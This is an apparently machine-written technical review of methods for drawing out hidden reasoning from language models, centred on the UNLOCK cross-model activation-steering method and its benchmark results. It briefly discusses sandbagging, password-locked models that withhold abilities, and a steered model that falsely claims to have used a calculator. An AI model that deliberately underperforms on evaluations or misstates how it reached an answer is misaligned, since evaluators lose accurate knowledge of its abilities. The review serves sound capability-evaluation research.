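# Eliciting hidden reasoning from locked language models without harming models that already show it

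## What it means for a language model's reasoning to be locked

Locked reasoning is reasoning that a language model fails to show, or shows only weakly, under a particular prompt. The term describes the observed behavior, whatever its cause. A model may get arithmetic problems wrong because nothing in the prompt led it to work through them, because someone trained it to get them wrong, or because it cannot do arithmetic. An intervention can bring out an ability the model already has, but only further training can supply one it lacks.

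The terms "locked" and "unlocked" come from Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026). Their method, UNLOCK, takes a pattern of internal activity that goes with reasoning in one model and adds it to another. They call a model locked when the desired behaviour is weak or absent, and unlocked when the model shows it reliably. They also describe the method as non-destructive, because in their tests it did not hold back models that already reasoned well. Judging either claim requires knowing what a low score meant before the intervention. People who test models for dangerous abilities face a more serious version of this problem, since a model might sandbag, or deliberately underperform on an evaluation it could pass.

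### Tokens, prompts and written steps

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token based on the tokens so far. A sampling rule picks one, the program adds it to the text, and the process repeats. Developers usually build language models in two stages. Pre-training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, partly by training it to imitate good answers and partly by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. Post-trained models tend to reason much better than base models in ordinary use, but researchers still disagree about how much of that reasoning was already in the base model.

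The wording of a prompt can matter as much as the training. A direct prompt asks for the answer without asking for steps, while a chain-of-thought (CoT) prompt asks the model to write out its steps first. Balasubramanian and colleagues' direct prompt tells the model to solve the question and put the answer at the end. Their CoT prompt tells it to reason step by step and ends with "Let's think step by step".

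In one of their examples, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the model has to work out how far he runs in a week. Under the direct prompt, Alibaba's base model Qwen1.5-14B answered 180, the result of leaving out one of the threes. When the same model wrote out the steps, it multiplied three sprints by three sessions to get nine, multiplied that by 60 and answered 540. The UNLOCK intervention produced these steps with the direct prompt still in place, but a CoT prompt usually has a similar effect on this model, raising its score on a set of such problems from 16.0% to 77.3%.

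Writing out steps helps because the model performs a roughly fixed amount of computation for each token, so an immediate answer has to rely on very little computation. Once the model has written "nine sprints", that result is part of its input, and only one multiplication remains.

That computation passes through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model holds a list of numbers, called hidden activations, for every token. In the models discussed here, each list has at least a thousand entries and can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. Suppose instead that the list had only two entries, and that over many questions it averaged (1, 4) under a direct prompt and (3, 5) under a CoT prompt. The difference, (2, 1), is a direction that leads from the direct-prompt average to the CoT average. A steering direction is a vector of this kind that an experimenter adds to the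 activations while the model writes, to shift its behaviour in a particular way.

Three benchmarks recur in this work. GSM8K consists of multi-step grade-school word problems, with 1,319 questions in its test set. MATH draws on American high-school mathematics competitions and is much harder. SVAMP contains short, easy word problems, made by altering existing ones to catch models that rely on surface cues. All three are usually scored by the share of final answers that are correct, so a lucky guess gets the same credit as a sound derivation.

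### Three states behind one low score

The base model Qwen2.5-1.5B answers 11.1% of GSM8K problems correctly under the direct prompt. At least three different states of the model could produce this score.

When a language model does not show a reasoning ability, the ability may be dormant, meaning that the model has it but does not use it under the given prompt. The ability may also be withheld because someone trained the model to hide it. Researchers build such models, including password-locked models, which show an ability only when the prompt contains a set phrase. Finally, the ability may be absent, in which case the model could gain it only by learning.

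Qwen2.5-1.5B scores 67.5% on GSM8K with the CoT prompt, so most of the ability the test requires was dormant. With the direct prompt, Google's gemma-2-2B scores 5.8% and the larger gemma-2-9B scores only 3.0%. With the CoT prompt, they score 13.3% and 66.6%. A tester who saw only the direct scores would have ranked the two gemma models in the wrong order and would not have known that gemma-2-9B could solve two thirds of the test.

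A model's score under one prompt depends on both what the model can do and how much of that ability the prompt brings out, so one score cannot determine both. A high score under any prompt shows that the model has the ability, provided that it has not memorised the answers, but low scores under every prompt tried do not rule the ability out, because an untried prompt might work. Gemma-2-2B illustrates this uncertainty. Its post-trained version reaches 60.3% on GSM8K, but we cannot tell from the scores alone whether post-training taught the skill or brought out an ability that the CoT prompt had missed. Distinguishing dormant abilities from absent ones requires other kinds of evidence.

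Dormant and withheld abilities are also hard to tell apart from the outside. Shigemura (2026), in *Learned but Not Expressed*, looked for stories and advice in which a problem goes away through divine intervention, coincidence or some other cause without a mechanism. He found none in 300 ordinary outputs from three commercial models, yet the same models produced examples in 80 to 87% of trials when he asked for them outright. Shigemura attributes the absence to alignment training that suppresses such content. But the ordinary prompts did not call for it, so a model that merely had no reason to produce it would also have produced none. The study is small, has a single annotator and does not concern reasoning, but it shows that a gap between what a model can produce and what it usually produces does not reveal its own cause.

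In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), the philosophers Jacqueline Harding and Nathaniel Sharadin propose, roughly, that a model has a capability when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". Under this definition, dormant and withheld abilities both count as capabilities. But an experimenter has to decide what counts as trying for a system that may have no intentions. A CoT prompt is one candidate for arithmetic, but a request to reason carefully may not test the ability of a model trained to withhold its arithmetic.

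"Reliably" also needs a numerical definition. A score of 11% could mean that the model always solves one question in nine and never the rest, or that it solves every question about one time in nine. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) therefore defines capability by the model's probability of answering each question correctly. It sets one threshold close to zero, below which success is practically impossible, and a higher one, above which success is reliable. The model sometimes solves the questions that fall between the two thresholds. For these questions, the difference between a dormant ability and an absent one is a matter of degree, and much of the disagreement about what reinforcement learning adds is about them.

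### The UNLOCK definitions, and where they strain

Balasubramanian and colleagues define a capability as a measurable behaviour. Take a model M, a range of questions q, a range of prompts p, and a measure m of how well the model does on each pair. The capability is present when

average of m(M; q, p) over all q and p ≥ τ

for some threshold τ, and when small changes in the wording of questions and prompts do not upset the result. They separate latent capabilities, which prompting or steering can elicit, from absent ones, which require explicit training. "Latent" here means what "dormant" means above. Withheld abilities have no place of their own in this scheme. One that yields to steering would pass for latent, and one that resists every attempt would pass for absent.

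Whether a model has a capability under this definition depends on which prompts are averaged. With τ set at 50% on GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B has the capability if all the prompts are CoT prompts (67.5%) and lacks it if all are direct (11.1%). An equal mix averages 39.3%, which fails at a threshold of 50% but passes at 30%. The stability requirement does not solve this problem. The two prompts differ by about a sentence. If that counts as a small change, the 56-point difference disqualifies the model. Calling it a large change would require a rule for telling small changes from large ones, which the definition lacks. The practical remedy is to specify the prompt whenever attributing a capability to a model.

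Their other distinction compares a base model M with its post-trained version M*. They compute the average gain from post-training,

Δ = average of [m(M*; q, p) − m(M; q, p)],

and call the capability atomic if Δ is no larger than a small margin ε, and non-atomic if it is larger. An atomic capability in this sense is one that was already present to nearly the same degree before post-training. It need not be simple or indivisible. They treat CoT reasoning as atomic and mathematical reasoning of the kind that post-training improves as non-atomic.

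Their own scores do not divide capabilities so neatly into atomic and non-atomic. With the CoT prompt on GSM8K, post-training lowers Qwen1.5-7B's score from 64.4% to 58.1%, which makes CoT reasoning atomic in that model, but raises gemma-2-9B's from 66.6% to 87.6%, which makes it non-atomic. Mathematical reasoning also changes category between benchmarks for the same pair of base and post-trained models. Post-training raises Qwen3-14B's score from 61.1% to 67.8% on AGIEval Math but lowers it from 34.7% to 27.9% on Minerva Math. Balasubramanian and colleagues allow for some of this variation, since they state that atomicity depends on the model's size, architecture and training data as well as on the capability. The dependence on the benchmark is harder to reconcile with their account, and it suggests that Δ measures how a particular round of post-training changed the score on a particular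 test.

The paper's main result on mathematics is harder to reconcile with the definition. Under that definition, a gain is non-atomic if it "cannot be explained by an already-present behavior". Yet steering, without any training of the model, raised the Qwen3-14B base model's score on AGIEval Math from 61.1% to 71.3%, above that of the post-trained version. Either the base model already had the ability and the definition misdescribes it, or the steering direction, which came from a post-trained 4B model, added something the base model lacked.

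Balasubramanian and colleagues call their own definitions "functionally incomplete", noting that CoT, which ought to be simple, is hard to transfer perfectly in gemma-2, while complex mathematical reasoning transfers in Qwen3. They suggest that atomicity should depend on how well one can isolate a capability in a model's internal activations, but they leave that to later work. If a capability is atomic when experimenters can isolate it as a direction, however, the finding that UNLOCK works best on atomic capabilities is nearly true by definition. To avoid this circularity, the definition would need a measure of isolation that does not depend on whether the transfer succeeded.

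### Models with a thinking switch

Hybrid reasoning models are the hardest to fit into these categories. A hybrid model has one set of weights and two modes. In think mode, it writes a long chain of reasoning inside a marked block and then answers. In no-think mode, it is supposed to answer straight away. Such models are common. Of the 21 open multimodal models that *S1Arena-MM* (2026) compares, 13 have an official thinking mode.

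Alibaba's Qwen3 models use a few tokens to switch off reasoning. In no-think mode, the chat template, which is the fixed text around a user's question, inserts an empty, closed reasoning block so that the model's turn begins as though the reasoning were over. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) explains that the developers taught the largest models to respond to this block by first training them to reason, then fine-tuning them on a mixture of thinking and non-thinking answers. Smaller models, including the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, learned both modes by imitating larger ones.

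The weights are the same in both modes, so any ability that appears in think mode must also be present in no-think mode. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, measured the difference for Qwen3-8B on AIME24, the 30 questions of a demanding American mathematics competition from 2024. The model scored 63% in think mode, using about 11,394 tokens per answer, and 24% in no-think mode, using 4,062.

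Qwen3-8B is meant to answer directly in no-think mode, but it used four thousand tokens. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older model without a thinking mode, used 1,729 on the same questions and scored 6.67%. Qwen3-8B also produced 184 reflection words such as "wait" and "hmm" in no-think mode, compared with 12,184 in think mode and none from the older model. Wang and colleagues had another language model judge the no-think answers of three Qwen3 models, and it classed 92 to 100% of the answers as containing reasoning outside the empty block. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) describes the no-think setting of such models as "a softened form of thinking".

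Some of that leftover reasoning may occur only because the prompt asks for it. In the AIME problem that Wang and colleagues use as an example, the template closes the reasoning block, but the question begins with an instruction to reason step by step. No-think mode is therefore not equivalent to a direct prompt, and a study that treats them as equal will misjudge how much reasoning it has locked. The older Qwen2.5 model is also an imperfect comparison because it differs from Qwen3-8B in much more than the switch. Wang and colleagues provide a better comparison with models they trained from the same starting point, in which training on reasoning did affect the mode that was supposed to exclude it. On MATH500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, a model trained only on no-think answers scored 53.1% with 430 tokens per answer, while a hybrid model in no-think mode scored 77.4% with 2,971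 tokens.

In *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) find a wider gap on a larger set, the 90 AIME problems from 2022 to 2024. Qwen3-8B gets 17% of them right in no-think mode and 74% in think mode. They conclude that the template hides the capability without removing it, which is hard to dispute because both modes use the same weights.

It is less clear whether to call the hidden part dormant or withheld. It is dormant in that a small change of prompt restores it. But developers also trained the model to hold back its long reasoning when a particular cue appears, much as a password lock would, except that the motive is to save computation and the cue is public. The case does rule out treating "locked" as a property that a model either has or lacks. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a benchmark in which models cooperate in teams, the newer Qwen-3.8-Flash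 succeeded in 20.4% of episodes with thinking off, 30.6% with thinking capped at 4,096 tokens and 59.7% with no cap.

A low score can also come from a cap on output length rather than from any of the three states. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, limited to 256 output tokens on GSM8K, scores 87.5% in no-think mode and 18.0% in think mode. In think mode, 98.6% of answers hit the limit before finishing, and the few that finished were all correct. The low score therefore comes from the token limit and is no reason to try to unlock the model.

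### Gap recovered

To compare interventions across models, one needs a measure that takes account of how much there was to recover. Gap recovered is the share of the distance between the locked score and a reference score that an intervention closes:

gap recovered = (after − locked) / (reference − locked)

The reference condition is the model or prompt whose score represents the full ability. On GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B has a locked score of 11.1% with the direct prompt and a reference score of 67.5% with the CoT prompt. With UNLOCK, it scores 59.7% on the direct prompt. UNLOCK therefore closes (59.7 − 11.1) / (67.5 − 11.1) = 48.6 / 56.4, or about 86%, of the gap between the locked and reference scores.

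The measure also suits hybrid models, with no-think mode as the locked condition and think mode as the reference. Liu and Honavar (2026), in *Thinking Leakage*, subtracted the average activations in no-think mode from those in think mode, then added the resulting direction to the model's activations while it ran in no-think mode. At the best strength, this closed roughly 70% of the accuracy gap between the two modes on each of three models.

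The table applies the formula to scores from Balasubramanian and colleagues, with the CoT prompt as the reference throughout.

| Base model and benchmark | Direct prompt (%) | With UNLOCK (%) | CoT prompt (%) | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GSM8K | 11.1 | 59.7 | 67.5 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH | 13.5 | 31.2 | 30.8 | 102% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, SVAMP | 48.0 | 78.0 | 76.3 | 106% |
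| gemma-2-2B, GSM8K | 5.8 | 9.5 | 13.3 | 49% |
| gemma-2-2B, SVAMP | 36.7 | 37.7 | 31.7 | no meaning |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 85.2 | 85.3 | 87.0 | 6% |

Values slightly above 100% are not necessarily remarkable, because the CoT prompt is only one way to elicit the ability and may not be the best. The reference score for Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K seems sound. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* gives 68.54% for the same base model, and using that figure would change the result from 86% to 85%.

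In other cases, the share of the gap recovered depends heavily on the reference score. Gemma-2-2B recovers 49% of its gap on GSM8K if the reference is its own CoT score of 13.3%, but only 7% if the reference is the post-trained version's 60.3%. The post-trained score may include abilities the model learned in post-training, so the 7% figure doesn't isolate the recovery of reasoning it already had. On SVAMP, the CoT prompt lowers Gemma-2-2B's score, which makes the denominator negative and the ratio meaningless.

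Qwen2.5-7B fails in another way, because it often writes out its steps even under the direct prompt. Its gap on GSM8K is therefore 1.8 points, or about 24 questions, and the 6% in the table represents a gain of one or two questions. For a model that already reasons, the useful measurement is how much the intervention lowers its performance. An experimenter can call the intervention non-destructive only if they decided beforehand how large a loss would count as harm.

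## Unlocking reasoning with a direction borrowed from another model

UNLOCK shifts a model's hidden activations, without changing its weights, while the model answers a direct prompt. The steering direction comes from a second model. Balasubramanian and colleagues, who published the method in April 2026, call the second model the source and the model they want to unlock the target.

Researchers usually compute a steering direction in the model they want to steer, but some had already moved directions between models. *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models* (Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues, 2025) transferred directions for refusing harmful requests and for removing backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (Bello, Das and colleagues, 2025) proposed that an affine map,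 a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift, relates the activations of different models, and tested whether directions mapped this way from small models to large ones keep their effect. The work closest to UNLOCK is *Command-V* (Wang, Schwarzschild and colleagues, 2025), which copied adapters, small add-ons that alter activations, from one model to another and tested this on several behaviours, including automatic chain-of-thought reasoning. UNLOCK computes its direction by subtraction, so it doesn't require training an adapter.

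### How the method works

The experimenter needs two versions of the source model, one unlocked and one locked. For CoT reasoning, both are the same model, but the unlocked version receives the CoT prompt and the locked version receives the direct prompt. For mathematical reasoning, the unlocked version is a post-trained model, the locked version is its base model, and both receive the CoT prompt.

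The experimenter runs n questions through both versions and records the activations at the last token of each prompt, just before the answer begins. At a given layer, the difference for question i is

d_i = h_unlocked(q_i) − h_locked(q_i)

Balasubramanian and colleagues then reduce the n differences to one direction, v, by either averaging them or taking their first principal component, the direction along which they vary most. They found that neither method was consistently better.

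The target cannot use v as it stands. The two models may have different numbers of dimensions, and even when the numbers match, the same entry in the list need not mean the same thing in both. So the experimenter runs a set of questions through the locked source and the locked target and fits a matrix W that translates one set of activations into the other as closely as possible:

W h_source(q_i) ≈ h_target(q_i)

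Balasubramanian and colleagues limit the rank of W to a chosen number k, so W reduces each source activation to k numbers and builds the target activation from those alone. They do this because data is scarce. If the source has 5,000 dimensions and the target 4,000, an unrestricted W has 20 million entries, but 512 questions supply only about two million target values to fit them to. Such a matrix can match its examples exactly and still translate other activations badly. At rank 64, W has fewer than 600,000 free parameters.

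Layers have to be paired as well, and UNLOCK pairs them by relative depth. If the source has 40 layers and the target 32, layer 20 of the source goes with layer 16 of the target, since each is halfway through its model. The experimenter translates v at the paired layer and scales the result to length one:

u = W v / ‖W v‖

The double bars stand for the length of a vector. While the target writes its answer, the program replaces its activation h with

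h′ = ‖h‖ · (h + α‖h‖u) / ‖h + α‖h‖u‖

where α is the strength of the intervention. Take an activation h = (3, 4), which has length 5, a unit direction u = (1, 0) and a strength of 0.1. The program adds 0.1 × 5 × (1, 0) = (0.5, 0), which gives (3.5, 4). That vector has length 5.32, so the program multiplies it by 5/5.32 to restore the original length and arrives at about (3.29, 3.76).

The activation has turned about four degrees towards u, and its length has not increased. At a strength of 0.1, the turn cannot exceed six degrees. Among the best settings that Balasubramanian and colleagues list, the largest strength is 0.5, which allows a turn of up to thirty degrees.

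They describe UNLOCK as training-free and label-free. No step updates any weights, and computing v and W requires questions but no answers. However, to choose good values of n, k and α, the experimenter has to score trial runs against known answers. In the mathematics experiments, they chose these values using either 32 questions held back from each benchmark or two other sets of problems.

### Results for chain-of-thought reasoning

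The table gives GSM8K scores, with answers limited to 512 tokens. OLMo-2 is a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

| Target | Source | Direct prompt (%) | With UNLOCK (%) | CoT prompt (%) | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | Qwen1.5-14B | 9.2 | 56.0 | 64.4 | 85% |
| Qwen1.5-14B | Qwen1.5-7B | 16.0 | 74.4 | 77.3 | 95% |
| gemma-2-9B | gemma-2-2B | 3.0 | 60.1 | 66.6 | 90% |
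| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-1B | 10.0 | 63.4 | 53.8 | 122% |
| OLMo-2-7B | OLMo-2-13B | 10.0 | 36.1 | 53.8 | 60% |
| OLMo-2-13B | OLMo-2-7B | 18.7 | 45.8 | 67.1 | 56% |

On MATH, UNLOCK raised Qwen1.5-7B from 8.0% to 20.1% and Qwen1.5-14B from 16.0% to 31.2%, in both cases above the CoT prompt's scores of 17.9% and 26.8%. (One table in the first version of the paper prints 10.1% for the 7B model, but 20.1% agrees with the 12.1-point gain in the abstract.)

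The gemma-2-9B result is the best evidence that the target model already had the ability. Its direction came from gemma-2-2B, which scores only 13.3% on GSM8K even with a CoT prompt, so the smaller model can hardly have supplied the skill that raised the target's score to 60.1%.

A CoT prompt, however, would have done slightly better and takes only one added sentence. Balasubramanian and colleagues compare UNLOCK to prompting, and their method of computing the direction makes the two more alike than they may appear. Their direct prompt ends with "Answer:", and their CoT prompt continues with "Let's think step by step." They record activations at the last token, so the difference between the two sets of activations partly reflects which phrase the model has just read. UNLOCK may be recreating in the target model the effect of reading the CoT sentence. That would still count as bringing out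 a dormant ability, but it would be less surprising than finding reasoning itself stored as a direction.

The source model can come from a different family. In these tests, the unlocked source was the chat version of a Qwen1.5 model, so the direction combined the effects of the prompt and post-training. A direction from Qwen1.5-14B brought gemma-2-9B to 60.5% on GSM8K, almost the same score as with gemma-2-2B's direction, and brought OLMo-2-7B to 51.6%. A direction from the smaller Qwen1.5-7B brought gemma-2-9B to only 43.7%.

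Balasubramanian and colleagues also report that borrowing from a smaller model works better than borrowing from a larger one. They suggest that large models contain the mechanisms of small ones along with others, so a direction from a small model has something to act on in a large one. For Qwen1.5, they give average gains over the three benchmarks of 31.2 points from small to large and 25.0 points from large to small. The second figure is consistent with the misprinted MATH score. Using 20.1% instead raises that average to 28.4 points and narrows the gap from 6.2 points to 2.8. Between OLMo-2-7B and OLMo-2-13B, borrowing from the larger model works better, with an average gain of 15.2 points for the smaller model and 10.3 for the larger.

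How much a CoT prompt helps the target model may explain UNLOCK's gains better than the direction of transfer does. Averaged over the three benchmarks, the prompt raises gemma-2-9B's score by 48.2 points and gemma-2-2B's by 2, while UNLOCK raises them by 44.4 and 1.6 points.

### Results for mathematical reasoning

In the mathematics experiments, every model gets a CoT prompt, so the direction has to elicit something the prompt does not. Balasubramanian and colleagues tried two ways of computing the direction. The task-conditioned version uses questions from the benchmark being tested, which are relevant but few. The task-agnostic version computes one direction from the much larger MATH dataset and applies it unchanged to four other benchmarks. The task-agnostic version did better in 70% of comparisons when the direction came from the smaller model, and the task-conditioned version did better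 in 69.5% when it came from the larger one.

Their best-known result comes from the task-agnostic version, which used a direction from Qwen3-4B to raise the Qwen3-14B base model's score on AGIEval Math from 61.1% to 71.3%. The post-trained 14B scored 67.8%, so a vector computed in a model less than a third the size appears to have raised the score more than Alibaba's own post-training did.

The 67.8% is the weak point of the comparison. To treat all models alike, Balasubramanian and colleagues ran the post-trained ones without their chat templates and cut off every answer at 4,096 tokens. Post-trained Qwen3 models learned to answer inside a template, which also tells them whether to think at length, and when they do, they can need far more than 4,096 tokens. Qwen3-8B used more than 11,000 tokens per answer on AIME24. The post-trained 4B model also beat both the 8B and the 14B on all four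 benchmarks, and its 75.6% on AGIEval Math was well above the 14B's score. The smallest of the three is unlikely to be the best at math, so the test conditions probably lowered the scores of the larger two.

The gain of 10.2 points over the base model is more reliable, since both runs used the same prompt and limit. How impressive it looks depends on the reference model. UNLOCK recovered 152% of the gap to the post-trained 14B, but only 70% of the gap to the post-trained 4B. Using a properly run 14B as the reference might lower the figure below 70%.

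Other models gained less. The table shows AGIEval Math scores for task-agnostic transfer from a smaller model of the same family. The post-trained scores are uncertain for the same reason as before. If those conditions lowered the scores, the true shares would be even smaller.

| Target (source) | Base model (%) | With UNLOCK (%) | Post-trained (%) | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B (4B) | 61.1 | 71.3 | 67.8 | 152% |
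| Qwen3-8B (4B) | 53.6 | 57.6 | 64.0 | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (1.5B) | 48.2 | 50.0 | 54.7 | 28% |
| Qwen2.5-14B (1.5B) | 52.2 | 55.5 | 65.7 | 24% |
| Ministral-3-8B (3B) | 50.7 | 54.0 | 70.6 | 17% |
| gemma-3-12B (4B) | 33.1 | 33.7 | 76.7 | 1% |

Taking the direction from a stronger model helps a little. Qwen2.5-14B reached 58.0% with a direction from DLER-R1-7B, a version of Qwen2.5-7B that NVIDIA trained for mathematics, compared with 55.5% with one from the ordinary 1.5B model. DLER-R1-7B itself scores 80.7% on the same test, and most of the difference between it and its base model did not transfer.

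UNLOCK could lower a smaller model's score when the direction came from a larger one. A task-agnostic direction from the 14B model reduced the Qwen3-4B base model's AGIEval score from 52.3% to 49.5%, although a task-conditioned direction from the same source raised it to 58.9%.

Where the ability came from is also less clear here. In the CoT experiments, a weak source unlocked a strong target, but here the post-trained 4B model outscored the steered 14B on three of the four benchmarks. One fixed vector per layer cannot hold the solutions to hundreds of problems, so the 14B must have done the mathematics itself. The vector could still have transferred a general tendency that the base model lacked. Balasubramanian and colleagues observed that answers became longer, opened in fewer ways and were formatted more regularly, any of which might have raised the score.

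One of Balasubramanian and colleagues' examples of better reasoning calls for some caution. The problem asks for the fourth root of 1,134,508,901 to the nearest integer. The unsteered model used multiplication to find that the root lies between 183 and 184, then wrongly picked 183. The steered model wrote that it had used a calculator, gave the root as 183.57 and rounded to 184, the right answer, but it had no calculator. The paper presents this as a gain in coherence, though the unsteered model's attempt contains far more reasoning.

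### Sensitivity to settings

UNLOCK has no standard settings. Balasubramanian and colleagues list the best combination for each of 24 pairings of models and benchmark in the CoT experiments, and the combinations have little in common. A few of them show the range:

| Target (source), benchmark | Direction from | Questions n | Rank k | Strength α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B (14B), GSM8K | average | 512 | 64 | 0.1 |
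| Qwen1.5-14B (7B), GSM8K | principal component | 128 | 4 | 0.1 |
| Qwen1.5-14B (7B), MATH | principal component | 512 | 512 | 0.1 |
| OLMo-2-7B (1B), GSM8K | average | 1,024 | 1,024 | 0.5 |
| OLMo-2-7B (1B), MATH | average | 128 | 4 | 0.2 |
| gemma-2-9B (2B), SVAMP | principal component | 4 | 1 | 0.2 |

In OLMo-2-7B, they found that the method succeeds in "localized 'pockets'" of the space of settings. Anyone who tries it on a new model therefore has to search for settings that work, and a failed attempt may mean only that the search missed them. This limits UNLOCK's usefulness for ruling out a hidden ability.

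The transfer failed in different ways at low and high ranks. With four questions and a rank of 4, Qwen1.5-14B wrote a single line of arithmetic and no explanation. Asked how many pages James writes in a year if he sends a three-page letter to each of two friends twice a week, it multiplied 24 by 2 by 52 and answered 2,496, four times the correct 624. At ranks of 256 and 512, the same model reasoned in Chinese about questions posed in English. In one case, it worked out the price of a pair of shoes from a budget and a list of purchases and correctly answered $41, whereas the locked model had answered $115. Balasubramanian and colleagues class this as a failed transfer, although it would count as a success if scored only on the final answer.

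They attribute the Chinese output to overfitting, since the error of the translation between models rises once k passes about 128. This explanation fits only some of the evidence. A rank of 512 with 512 questions produced Chinese reasoning on one word problem, but it was also Qwen1.5-14B's best setting on MATH. OLMo-2-7B made its largest gain, from 10.0% to 63.4% on GSM8K, at a rank of 1,024. Low rank seems to be a sensible default for UNLOCK, though nobody has explained the exceptions.

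When W has rank 1, it maps every vector onto the same line, so after scaling to length one the result can only be a certain direction u or its opposite, −u. Fitting W to activations under the direct prompt determines the line, and the source's reasoning direction determines only the sign. Any other direction from the source, translated by the same W, would therefore have given the target either the same push or the reverse. Yet rank 1 was the best setting for gemma-2-9B on SVAMP, where the score rose from 21.0% to 74.3%. The detailed content of gemma-2-2B's reasoning direction cannot have caused that gain, because the translation preserved almost none of it.

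### The Master Key Hypothesis

Balasubramanian and colleagues call the transferred direction a master key, and they offer a hypothesis to explain why it works. The Master Key Hypothesis holds that a capability corresponds to a direction within a small subspace of a model's activations, and that a linear map can carry this direction into the matching subspace of another model. In symbols, with v₁ and v₂ as the capability's directions in the two models,

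P₂(v₂) ≈ f(P₁(v₁))

P₁ and P₂ reduce each model's activations to the same small number of dimensions, and f is the linear map between the reduced spaces.

They give three kinds of evidence. First, directions transfer between models of different sizes and sometimes between model families. Second, the directions seem to occupy few dimensions. When they computed a separate difference for each question, the set of differences behaved as though it had between 4 and 12 dimensions, out of a thousand or more. Third, transfer works best where the target model already shows some of the ability.

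The second kind of evidence is weaker than it looks for CoT reasoning because the calculation does not first subtract the average difference. Any shift that all questions share therefore lowers the estimate, and ending every CoT prompt with the same sentence produces such a shift.

The claim that transfer works best where the ability already exists risks being circular, like the account of atomic capabilities, because it can attribute any failed transfer to a missing ability. To make a real prediction, it needs separate evidence that the target model has the ability. The CoT prompt provides this evidence for CoT reasoning, and the predictions hold up fairly well. Mathematical reasoning has no such check, so the main sign that the target had the ability is that the transfer succeeded.

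The formula suggests a more direct test, computing v₂ in the target itself and comparing it with the translated v₁. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this kind of direction as a baseline, adding a model's own CoT-minus-direct difference back to that model as it begins to answer. Balasubramanian and colleagues do not report how v₂ compares with the translated v₁ in their targets, or what happens when W translates a random direction. That second test would show whether the added direction has to be related to reasoning.

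Researchers have begun to run such controls in other settings. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) studies bad behaviour that spreads beyond the narrow task a model was trained on. It compares each direction with controls of equal length: a random direction, one at right angles to the original, and one from the wrong layer or the wrong source. It counts an effect as specific to the original direction only if every control produces less than half that effect.

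*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) is the closest thing to an independent test of UNLOCK's central idea, although its purpose was to shorten reasoning. Vitenko trained one model to describe activations in words and another to turn the descriptions back into activations. At 35 points where Qwen3-1.7B was about to express doubt about its work, Vitenko edited the description to predict that the model would continue the solution. The steering direction was the average change this produced in the rebuilt activations. Vitenko then used linear maps to transfer the direction to three larger Qwen3 models, with 8, 30 and 235 billion parameters.

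On 400 MATH problems, the translated direction cut the number of tokens by 30 to 35% in the larger models, and accuracy fell by less than one point. Random directions sent through the same maps made the answers 3.5 to 7.2% longer. Vitenko also ran a test close to the missing comparison, using a simpler direction made by subtracting average activations. The direction made in the 1.7B model saved 22.0% of tokens after translation into the 8B model, while one made in the 8B model itself saved 26.7%, which suggests that translation kept about four fifths of the effect.

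These results support the claim that one linear map can transfer a specific behaviour between related models. They give weaker support to the low-rank part of the hypothesis, because Vitenko did not restrict the rank of the maps. Overfitting may not fully explain the Chinese output, because the 1.7B model also switched into Chinese in 37% of its attempts at competition problems when steered at full strength with its own direction, without a map. Accuracy on those problems fell by 3 to 7 points at every model size, more than the two-point loss Vitenko had set in advance as the limit. The study tested only models from the Qwen3 family.

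*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) reports that directions failed to transfer between two models of equal size. It projected directions for six reasoning behaviours, such as restating the problem, from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Only the direction for breaking a problem into subgoals correlated more than negligibly with the matching behaviour in the second model, and that correlation was weak, at 0.16. Steering along four of the directions at nine strengths had no consistent effect on accuracy, length or the behaviours. These behaviours are much narrower than step-by-step reasoning, which almost any suitable nudge might trigger. If transfer works only for the broad switch into written reasoning, the hypothesis covers far less than capabilities in general.

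Even for that switch, one direction per capability may not be enough. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, built a separate direction for every question. They inserted activations from a model's CoT run into its direct-prompt run and noted which led to the right answer. Then, before the answer began, they turned the direct prompt's last activation once towards a direction built from the successes and failures. Over 25 tasks, this raised LLaMA 3.1 8B's average accuracy under the direct prompt from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for a CoT prompt, and used a tenth as many tokens. The procedure needs the correct answer to each question to sort the activations, so it can't be used on questions whose answers are unknown, and the direction may contain part of the answer. Still, the result suggests that much of what a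 push can bring out depends on the question.

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have independently replicated UNLOCK's scores. In the most directly relevant follow-up, *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) studied how to pair layers between models. They trained a small network to translate activations between 42 ordered pairs of models, letting it draw on several source layers for each target layer. They scored translations by how often the nearest real activation in the target model came from the same prompt. For transfer from smaller to larger models, the learned pairing succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 69% for pairing layers by relative depth.

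Relative depth was the best of the simpler methods overall, so it was a reasonable choice for UNLOCK. But the learned pairing had its largest advantage when the two models came from different families, and Sudakov and colleagues found that translations involving gemma-2-2B were consistently worse than the rest. Some of UNLOCK's failures may therefore come from a poor translation, and those failures would be weak evidence about whether the target had the ability.

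## Unlocking reasoning through prompts, sampling, output probabilities and weights

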